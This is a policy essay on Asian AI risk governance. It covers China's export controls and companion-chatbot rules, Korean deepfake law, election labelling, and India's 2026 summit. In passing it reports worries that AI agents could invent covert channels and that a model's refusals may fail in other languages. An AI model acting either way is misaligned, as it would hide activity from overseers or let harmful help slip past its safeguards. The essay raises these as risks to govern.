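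In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services. He urged the country to improve all aspects of its AI security, Channel NewsAsia reported.

His ministry is responsible for counter-intelligence, so he has a reason to emphasise foreign threats. The worry is still reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software could find them in Chinese power stations and banks. Restricting access to Mythos helps protect China from criminals, but not from the US government, which presumably has access. Webster doubts that such models fundamentally change China's position, because China was already very vulnerable to American sabotage and espionage.

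Chen's warning can support either side of the debate about open weights. If American agencies have powerful hacking tools, Chinese defenders need strong models they can run themselves. But publishing those models would also give them to criminals and hostile states that have nothing as good.

### The October 2026 export controls

The draft export rule of 16 October 2026, from China's commerce and science ministries, covers 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent malicious groups from attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

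The draft sets different rules for two closely related cyber capabilities. It would ban the export of AI that creates malicious code and evades detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical systems. AI that helps people discover vulnerabilities would need only a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model like GLM-5.3 that finds flaws may also be able to write the code to exploit them, so whether its export is banned or just needs a licence could depend on how regulators test it.

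The draft would also require a licence for the most capable general models, based on their size, training and ranking. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest had used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four Chinese models had at least two trillion parameters, so size is the more important test for now. A company could keep its model just below two trillion parameters, but the model would still need a licence if it entered a global top ten.

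The ministries propose to automatically approve open-source releases of technology that needs a licence. Colville expects open releases to continue, with more emphasis on monitoring than stopping them. A commerce ministry spokesperson implied that companies could report a release and go ahead at once. But automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, and the government could use the new procedure to delay or block a release.

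The exemption for technology that is already public is sensible, because no licence can recall a published model. But as ChinaTalk points out, it gives companies a reason to publish powerful models before the rules take effect. A rushed release would be the worst outcome for a model that could help attackers.

Preventing misuse is only part of the controls' purpose. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protecting Chinese intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities mainly as protecting state security. The provisions on biology support this reading. The same announcement would ban the export of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or giving them new abilities, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), but none of the AI entries in Colville's summary is based on a model's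 knowledge of pathogens. A small model with dangerous biological knowledge might therefore need no licence.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, but as of 20 November it was still unclear exactly which activities they must register. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns that businesses in India that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba may not be able to count on future releases. They can keep running the models they have already downloaded, because Beijing cannot recall those copies.

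## Harms to people and public order today

Governments in Asia have mostly responded to extreme risks with guidance and plans, but they have passed enforceable rules against several present harms. Some of these harms affect a particular person, such as a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude video of her. Others disrupt public order, meaning the ordinary working of society. For example, a fabricated report that a bank is about to fail can start a run on it.

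One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the harm would remain if everyone directly involved had agreed. The video would not wrong the woman if she had freely consented to it. But a government that wants more marriages may object to an adult spending every evening with an AI boyfriend, even if that adult is happy to do so.

Asian rules often aim to protect both people and public order. China's measures on human-like AI services aim to safeguard national security and the public interest as well as individuals' rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

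### China's rules on AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that keep playing the same character, such as a friend, a lover or a dead relative. Users had created more than eight million AI characters on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, according to IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'*, though not all of them were companions.

The official figures measure enforcement rather than how much users depend on AI companions. The Indian Express' *Why AI 'girlfriends', virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* reports that the CAC had more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products removed in a campaign that began in April 2026. The first phase concentrated on agents that steal data or login details, so we can learn little about lonely users from that total.

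Chinese regulators relied largely on American evidence when they acted on AI companions. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, found no comparably publicised suicide in China, but Chinese policy discussions often cite a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai. Regulators could also draw on China's existing limits on how long minors may play video games.

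The final measures, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking in order to maintain an emotional relationship. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools.

A provider must tell users that they are talking to AI, and must end the conversation when a user asks to leave. It must not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. If a user seems suicidal or is losing a lot of money, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user how long the session has lasted. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes this reminder as a measure for people who seem addicted, but it applies to everyone in a full Japanese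 translation of the rules by the law firm City-Yuwa.

The rules for minors are stricter and depend on age.

| Service or safeguard | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Other emotional companion | Only with a parent's or guardian's consent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Special mode for minors | Required | Required | Not required |

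In the special mode, parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers have to identify minors, which is difficult without collecting more personal data. Sixth Tone reported that several companion apps began asking for identity documents after the rules took effect.

The agencies softened other parts of the December 2025 draft. The draft required a human to take over a conversation about self-harm, and companies would have found it hard to provide the staff. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum also warned that a stranger suddenly entering a private conversation could make matters worse. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the final text requires only "necessary intervention measures". The draft also required companies to get each user's consent before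 training models on their conversations. The final rule requires consent only for sensitive personal information.

The fines under China's rules for AI companions are tiny for a large company. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations and reach 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The power to shut down a service probably matters more, as does app stores' duty to check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment.

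ByteDance and Alibaba closed the companion features of their main chatbots on the day the rules began, and Tencent had already done so. The measures did not require them to take companions away from adults. ByteDance kept part of the business by directing users to another of its apps. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a 24-year-old, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words. Her grief is evidence of the attachment that worried the regulators, but it is also a harm that the sudden closure caused.

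### A consumer problem or a slow loss of autonomy

One can treat AI companions as faulty consumer products. On this view, the harms are to individual users, such as lost sleep, wasted money, leaked secrets or encouragement to commit suicide, and sensible remedies are warnings, an easy way to quit and limits on children's spending.

Another concern is how emotional dependence on AI could change people over many years. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar in Beijing, told a Chinese magazine that it can weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts and build deep relationships. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, interviewed in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), describes a closed loop of "emotional solipsism", in which users talk to something that always agrees with them and gradually lose the ability to reflect on themselves.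 If this happened to millions of people, fewer might marry or have children, and companies would have considerable influence over what their users want.

These readings don't divide neatly into present and long-term risks, because the same conversations can cause both kinds of harm. A woman who talks to an AI boyfriend for two hours every evening may give away private information tonight and find in ten years that she has never learned to settle a quarrel. Neither harm requires AI to improve. The second resembles the gradual displacement of humans that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since each step is voluntary and profitable for the company.

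The evidence for the second reading is much weaker. A court can examine one user's chat records, but nobody can tell from those records whether companions are changing family life across a country. Loneliness may also be the cause of companion use, not the result. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that she turned to AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. For someone like her, a companion might be a temporary help.

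Song also suspects that the government wants women to have more babies. The rules do not mention births, and their strictest provisions protect children, which is unlikely to raise the birth rate soon. They also encourage AI companionship for the elderly. But the agencies forbade services that induce dependence and damage adults' "real interpersonal relationships", so their concerns went beyond consumer protection.

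California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also requires disclosure, break reminders and referrals to suicide prevention services. Singer and Sheehan contrast China's two-hour reminder with California's three-hour one, though California's applies only to users the operator knows are minors. The larger difference is in enforcement. Californians can sue companies for damages, while in China the CAC supervises them. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans manipulation that causes significant harm, but it doesn't require breaks.

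Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, except in extreme cases such as suicide. She thinks Chinese regulators start from the view that users are vulnerable and belong to a network of social relations, which fits the ban on damaging real relationships. However, she based the comparison on a draft that was stricter than the final rules, which leave adults free to have an AI partner.

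### Sexual deepfakes in South Korea

South Korean police received reports of 4,411 digital sex crimes between November 2025 and October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Teenagers account for nearly half of digital sex crime suspects* (2026). Deepfakes accounted for 26.5% of them, or about 1,170 cases, and teenagers made up 59.5% of those suspected of creating the deepfakes. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that a state support centre counted 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, though this figure covers all digital sex crimes, not only those involving deepfakes.

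South Korea's National Assembly changed the law on sexual crimes in September 2024, after reports that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing deepfake nude images of students and teachers. Making such an image without the person's consent can now bring up to seven years in prison, even if the maker never meant to share it. Possessing, buying or viewing one is also a crime, as a police official stressed in ZUM News' *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. A further change allowed police to investigate undercover when the victims are adults.

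This law mainly protects individuals, and the test of consent suits that purpose. Punishing viewers goes further than punishing the maker, but it still serves the victim, because each new viewer adds to her humiliation and demand encourages people to make more such material.

The figures don't yet show whether the law works. The Korea Herald reports that officials attributed an earlier sharp rise partly to better AI tools and partly to the law, which had made more conduct punishable. The latest figures suggest a fall. Police had recorded 1,553 deepfake cases, 35.2% of the total, in a 2025 crackdown, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). But a drop in one category could hide cases that police have put in another. Financial News (2026) gives 1,827 offences for a crackdown when it includes deepfake sexual material involving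 minors.

Deterrence is also difficult because many offenders are children who may not realise that a prank is a serious crime. Police plan more school visits and are pursuing website operators based abroad. In the year to October 2026 they caught 38 key suspects behind illegal websites and had about 70 sites shut down or stripped of their original content. Pursuing operators may achieve more than prosecuting individual children, but a victim's picture can spread long before police find the operator.

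EU law on sexual deepfakes is narrower than South Korea's. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them publicly without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to punish people who only watch. South Korea's viewing offence is easier to apply to closed chat groups, where police may find many viewers and never learn who made the video. It also gives police more reason to search private phones.

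### False information and elections

Election deepfakes can harm a person and public order at the same time. For example, a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe damages the candidate's reputation and may mislead voters.

Taiwan regards false information as partly a threat from China. Its National Security Bureau counted about 2.16 million pieces of false or biased information in 2024, up from 1.33 million the year before. The count covers posts of all kinds and doesn't show how many were produced by AI. Taiwan's legislature amended the election laws in 2023 to deal with deepfakes. Candidates can ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake, and a platform has two days after being notified to remove it or restrict access. Anyone who spreads a deepfake to make a candidate lose can face up to seven years in prison.

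During the 2024 general election, India's Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. The Indian government also said it had ordered more than 1,400 web addresses blocked during the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, many of them for false or misleading content.

In February 2026 India amended its internet rules to require clear labels on realistic AI-generated images, sound and video, along with hidden data that helps trace their origin. Platforms must also remove unlawful material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36 hours.

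China's labelling rules and the technical standard that explains them both took effect on 1 September 2025, as Singer and Sheehan note. The rules require visible or audible labels, as well as hidden ones in a file's data. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires labelling. Before local elections in 2026, South Korean police raised their election crime response to the highest level and used AI to detect manipulated content, according to the OECD's *South Korean Police Deploy AI to Combat Election Misinformation* (2026).

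Labels help when the person who posts something is honest or the software adds the label automatically. They do much less against a foreign intelligence service that uses an open-weight model and strips out the hidden data. Labels tell people how a picture was made, not whether it is true. A genuine photograph of a riot in another country carries no AI label, but it may mislead voters more than an obvious cartoon that has one. If people get used to labels, they may trust unlabelled fakes more.

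The EU's AI Act requires similar labels. Providers must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them, with lighter duties for art and satire. California tried to go further with two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck both down in 2025. One conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the other with the constitutional protection of free speech. Taiwan's and India's removal duties would probably face the same obstacles in the United States.

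### Job loss as a threat to stability

Chinese officials worry about workers, such as translators, losing their income when companies replace them with software, but their AI risk documents put more weight on the wider effects. If many companies replace workers in the same year, whole towns may stop spending and young people may become angry at the government.

Sheehan and Singer trace a change in how TC260's framework describes AI's effect on work. In 2024 the committee wrote only that AI was changing traditional views on employment and challenging the "traditional social order". In 2025 it stated that AI reduces the value of labour in production, so that demand for traditional labour falls significantly. Such a fall across the economy would remain a problem for the state even if every dismissed worker received fair compensation.

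Young people already face a weak job market. Official statistics put unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at 18.9% in August 2025. A property slump and a record number of graduates also affected that figure, so it does not measure the effect of AI. But high youth unemployment gives the government reason to be nervous about a technology that can do entry-level office work.

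China's "AI+" plan urges companies to adopt AI throughout the economy, and the country has not banned them from automating jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI's effects on employment. Existing law gives workers some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about a map-data collector whose company had dismissed him because AI now did his work. Arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not make its employee bear the consequences.

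The ruling helps individual workers and also slows mass dismissals, which suits a government worried about unrest. It will do little for graduates whom companies never hire. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the risk of unrest could grow even if companies dismiss no one unlawfully.

The EU does not treat job loss from AI as a separate threat to public order. An older EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before mass dismissals, whatever the cause. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies to indicate in their layoff notices whether automation was a reason, which provides information but does not prevent dismissals.

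### Protection and censorship in the same rules

Critics object that governments can use "public order" to silence people, and China's rules on AI companions are good evidence for this. The first item on the rules' list of forbidden content includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, "historical nihilism" (the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its history) and anything that violates "socialist core values". Encouraging suicide is second on the list. Training data must also conform to socialist core values. The draft had also asked for respect for traditional culture, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

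A provider has to monitor intimate conversations to notice that a user is suicidal. The same system can look for political remarks, and the user can't tell what it is looking for. If a user talks about their grief over a relative's arrest, it may be safer for the provider if the AI companion changes the subject.

The political restrictions in China's July 2026 measures on companion apps are old. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI already required services to uphold socialist core values, so companion apps could not publish dissent under those rules either. The new parts of the measures mainly concern users. People can copy or delete their chat histories, parents can limit a child's spending, and providers generally cannot pass conversations to third parties without the user's clear consent. These provisions would be useful in any country, and someone who dislikes the political clauses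 has no reason to oppose them. Worryingly, though, the consent requirement does not apply where another law provides otherwise.

Vague wording also gives officials power even when their aims are good. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the companion rules for defining central concepts poorly and leaving it unclear whom they regulate. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and want mental condition to be considered too. A severely depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a pensioner in good mental health. Companies that are unsure what the rules allow have a reason to remove lawful services, and the closures in July suggest that some did.

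The same argument has taken place in Asian democracies, where opponents have had more success. Taiwan's communications regulator shelved a draft law on online platforms in 2022 after people complained that it threatened free speech. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an Indian rule that let a government unit identify false information about government business. Platforms that left the flagged posts up would have risked losing their legal protection. India's new three-hour deadline raises a related worry, because platforms have little time to check whether an order is lawful and will usually find it safer to delete the post.

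Independent courts therefore make a large difference. The Indian comedian Kunal Kamra and others brought the Bombay case and won. A Chinese user who lost an AI companion can complain to the company or the CAC, but a court would be unlikely to strike down the CAC's rule.

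## India and the risk of exclusion from AI

Besides the harms from AI in use, such as fraud, deepfakes and runaway agents, Indian officials worry about people losing out because they have no AI that works for them. India made this risk a main theme of the international AI summit it hosted in February 2026, and some supporters of that choice argue that talk of extinction had crowded out the subject.

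### Harm from the absence of AI

Exclusion is the harm people suffer because they lack computing power, AI models in their own languages, the skills to use AI, or a say in its rules. Suppose a rice farmer in eastern India speaks only Santali. When spots appear on her plants, she can't find an AI model that understands her question, and she loses the crop. A farmer who speaks English photographs the same spots, gets good advice and saves his crop. The first farmer's loss involved no attack or malfunction, so a ban on misuse or a safety test would not have prevented it.

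This harm is hard to measure because the farmer is no worse off than she was before such tools existed. She has only missed a benefit she could have had. She could become worse off than before if farmers with AI grow more and push down the price of rice, or if the government closes the local advice office because most people now use an app. Estimates of the missed benefits often come from people who sell AI. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the summit that advanced AI might bring India growth of 25% a year, though he conceded that such numbers might "sound absurd".

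Indian officials also use the word "exclusion" in another sense. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, lists it among AI's risks beside bias and unfair outcomes. There the word seems to refer to people an AI system wrongly leaves out, such as a widow who loses her pension because an algorithm rejects her papers. Spreading AI more widely would help the farmer who has none, but it could produce more cases like the widow's.

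### India's guidelines and safety institute

India's IT ministry released its main policy document on AI risk, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, on 5 November 2025. In it, a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, lists six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. The list does not include human extinction. The committee writes that loss of control could disrupt public order and safety, and that AI agents might invent covert ways of communicating. It recommends that a person review critical decisions, and suggests circuit-breakers where software acts too fast for human review, as in automated share trading.

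The six categories do not include exclusion from AI either. The closest entry is market concentration, which the committee lists as an example of a systemic risk. But the document promotes the spread of AI throughout. In the foreword, the ministry's top official calls the concentration of computing power, data and models in a few global players a "critical challenge". One of the seven guiding principles, "Innovation over Restraint", means that officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, all other things being equal. Read literally, this principle does not apply when one option is more dangerous. The committee goes further in its advice to regulators, who it says should avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless these are necessary, and give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being.

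The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law yet, because existing laws on data, consumers and crime cover many of the risks. It preferred voluntary measures that regulators might later make compulsory. Amlan Mohanty, a member of the committee, told DW that this gives developers more freedom than the EU's AI Act. The Press Information Bureau said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment" of high-risk AI, but that sounds stricter than the guidelines themselves, which mostly make recommendations. India does have binding rules in some areas, such as the deepfake rules it tightened three months later.

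The committee also wants India to assess risks from evidence of actual harm, and proposes a national database of AI incidents. The committee would encourage companies to report incidents without fear of penalties. The database could reveal much about fraud or biased lending, but it would miss exclusion from AI, because the committee uses the OECD's definition of an incident, under which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The database would therefore omit the Santali-speaking farmer, who had no system to report, and any catastrophe that has not happened yet. India would need other evidence for both, such as surveys of who can use AI and tests of what frontier models can do.

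To widen access, the government rents computing power to start-ups, researchers and developers at subsidised rates. By the end of August 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. It had also collected 1,500 datasets on a public platform and was supporting four start-ups in building Indian models. The committee adds that access can make AI safer, because developers need Indian test data to check whether a model treats Indians fairly, and computing power to find out whether safeguards still work when hundreds of millions of people use it.

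The IndiaAI Safety Institute is supposed to do much of this testing. The committee describes a central office that works through partner institutions, drafts standards, trains officials and advises regulators. The institute would also study AI's effects on jobs and competition, and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would have no enforcement powers, and bodies such as the central bank would keep theirs. The institute's proposed tasks focus more on fairness, explanations and deepfakes than on weapons knowledge or models that deceive their testers, though its general mandate to test AI systems for risks is broad enough to include those. The committee asked the government to give the institute adequate resources.

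### What governments and companies agreed in New Delhi

India organised the summit of 16 to 21 February 2026 around three themes, "people, planet and progress". Seven working groups dealt with skills, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience and energy use, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. About 600,000 people attended, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

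The signatories of the declaration, which an Indian embassy has published as AI Impact Summit (2026), recognise the importance of making AI more affordable and accessible to all countries. They also "take note" of a charter on spreading AI resources and of a platform for sharing successful uses. Both are voluntary, which made the declaration easy to join because a government could sign it without paying for any chips. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund.

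The absence of obligations probably also helped to win over the United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement. White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that his government totally rejects "global governance of AI". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may still support voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, voluntarily committed to publishing anonymised findings about how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and skills. They also committed to improving how they test AI in under-represented languages and cultures. This second commitment addresses exclusion directly, and it may also improve safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Tamil.

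These New Delhi promises are much weaker on severe risks than the ones companies made in Seoul in 2024. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the companies in Seoul agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. IAPS adds that several of them never published the safety frameworks they had promised.

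### Frontier safety at the summit

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi signatories wrote of "secure and trusted AI" instead and did not mention frontier AI. The working group on trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI in developing countries. The declaration recognises a very similar "Trusted AI Commons", so the signatories apparently kept the idea but dropped the word "safety".

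Much of the discussion of frontier risk took place outside the main programme. The organisation AI Safety Connect held three events that week, and at one of them Bengio warned that AI would be capable of most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades" (Asianet Newsable, *AI Safety Connect Summit in Delhi Focuses on Global Cooperation, Risks*). The event on the International AI Safety Report was at the Canadian embassy, where Bengio spoke by video because he was stuck in traffic (Nolan, 2026, *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, complained that people had discussed loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that it never reached the official outcome (BOOM, *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*).

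Ravindran rejects the view that India sidelined safety. More than 60% of the summit's events and discussions dealt with safety, trust or cross-border collaboration, according to the Carnegie Endowment's notes on a podcast with him. The figure is hard to interpret, because a session on trade in AI services could count as collaboration and one on labelling photographs could count as trust. Still, it shows that the declaration poorly reflects what people discussed. But governments will quote the declaration at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and it gives them nothing on frontier risk to build on.

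### The argument that extinction talk distracts

Supporters of India's approach often say that the world had been discussing the wrong dangers. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the case for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its complaint is that existential risk dominates many international forums and often overshadows more immediate problems. The full argument runs roughly like this:

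1. Governments, funders and the public have limited attention for AI.
2. Talk of extinction draws that attention away from present needs.
3. Poorer countries bear those needs most.
4. International summits should therefore put access first.

Attention is limited at a summit that lasts a few days, or in a ministry with a handful of AI specialists. It is less limited over several years, because a frightening subject can bring in people and money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the AI industry, observes that Britain's emphasis on existential risk in 2023 led to a heated debate about existing harms. In *Big bang, low bar* the philosopher Huw Price asks why people should not care about both. A small ministry could answer that its only expert does not have time to work on both.

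If talk of extinction can push access to AI off a summit's agenda, talk of access can also push out extinction. The second effect is better documented, since the New Delhi summit's declaration left out frontier AI, whereas Bletchley's still covered bias and privacy.

### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the most direct test of whether talk of extinction distracts people. In 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants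 then rated AI's capabilities and, in the later experiments, also the likelihood and impact of various outcomes.

If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, people who read about it should rate those harms lower. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

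| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
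| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one clearly distinguishable from chance. The only decrease, in perceived impact in the second experiment, just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The experiments are good evidence about Americans but much weaker evidence about India's case. None of the participants lived in India or any other developing country. Participants could also raise both scores at once, whereas a finance minister can't spend the same rupee on both problems. And the experiments covered harms that AI causes, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but not the situation of people who have no AI. Repeating them in Delhi with the same questions would therefore still not test whether fear of extinction distracts from exclusion.

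There is only indirect evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claims behind the distraction argument. Some critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people fear extinction.

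The history of the summits is also evidence against the claim that concern about extinction caused a lasting distraction. Two years after Bletchley, governments were mainly discussing inclusion, and India had built up its stock of subsidised chips. Both might have happened sooner if Britain had chosen another theme in 2023. But nobody has shown that any programme for wider access lost money to research on extinction, and the claim can't be established without such evidence.

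### Who bears the present needs

Poorer countries have the greatest need for access to AI, but deploying it on a large scale can be too expensive for them. Access is also uneven within India, where Ravindran's committee found that rural areas lag behind cities and that agriculture, health and education lag behind telecoms and media.

But access is only one of the present needs. Amnesty International criticised the summit for securing no concrete commitments against harmful uses of AI, and pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare administration (JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026)). People subjected to these systems need protection from AI, and wider adoption could leave them worse off. Indian programmers may also need protection, because the coding tools that AI companies were promoting in New Delhi could do part of the work of India's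 vast technology workforce. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* predicts that retraining will be "a drop in the bucket" if AI keeps improving at the pace many expect.

Summits should arguably focus on what countries cannot do alone, even if present needs are greatest in poorer countries. India can subsidise GPUs and pay for speech recordings in Santali without any other country's agreement, but it cannot make an American or Chinese laboratory test a model for weapons knowledge. This suggests using summits to address frontier risk and national budgets to fund access.

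India's access to AI also depends on foreign suppliers. According to BOOM, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so a country that wants more must usually buy from one of them or use their services. India uses "AI sovereignty" to mean building its own capability, according to IAPS, while Kratsios, speaking for the United States, presented it as owning and using the best technology, with America as the supplier. A summit could usefully settle the terms on which countries get chips and models, but the New Delhi declaration did not.

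### Catastrophes in poor countries

An AI catastrophe would also harm countries that had no part in building the AI. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, and it would probably kill a larger share of people where there are few hospitals. A cyberattack on payment systems could do more harm in a country like India, where the government has encouraged people to bank by phone. People who care most about the poor therefore have a reason to care about extreme risks too.

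India can reasonably reply that its guidelines cover loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure, so putting access first at a summit doesn't mean ignoring these dangers at home. Ravindran also defends the emphasis on access, arguing that it made little sense for a summit in the Global South to lead with existential risk when AI offered a real chance to improve healthcare, education and public services. A government whose citizens die of treatable diseases can fairly give weight to a benefit it expects soon. How much weight depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which neither side can estimate reliably.

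India could also say that it has little power over frontier AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that production is so concentrated that the US and China "don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". But supporters of AI Safety Connect argue in CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* that countries can influence AI development through coalitions, technical standards and government purchasing. This is more plausible for India than for most countries, because AI companies badly want its 1.4 billion potential customers. At the summit, India used that appeal mainly to attract investment.

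### Did "impact" serve citizens or companies?

Some critics accept that access matters but doubt that the summit was about it. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, describe the summit as under corporate influence. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who noted that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. Perrigo compares the summit to a trade fair and reports that the authorities allegedly evicted homeless people from the road to the venue.

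The investment figures partly support the critics. Companies announced more than $200 billion for AI in India, according to Singh and colleagues. BOOM objects that governments called for wider access while the biggest announcements determined who would build the next layer of the same concentrated infrastructure. A data centre near Mumbai may bring jobs and faster services, but if a foreign company owns it, India gains little say over the models that run there.

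India's defenders can point out that this was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation, and that the government planned to expand its stock of GPUs to 100,000 by the end of 2026. New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit* reports that Duddilla Sridhar Babu, a minister in the state of Telangana, said the Global South was writing safety standards itself rather than waiting for others to do so. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an American company that audits AI, liked the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" because it made human flourishing a credible subject for such a meeting.

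The summit's 600,000 visitors show great public interest, but the companies' promise to publish data on how people use AI will be a better test of what the summit achieved. Citizens will have gained something if Indian officials can use the data to see which jobs are disappearing and who still has no access to AI. However, the companies will choose what to publish, and they have little reason to publicise bad news.

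### Indian researchers and other South Asian governments

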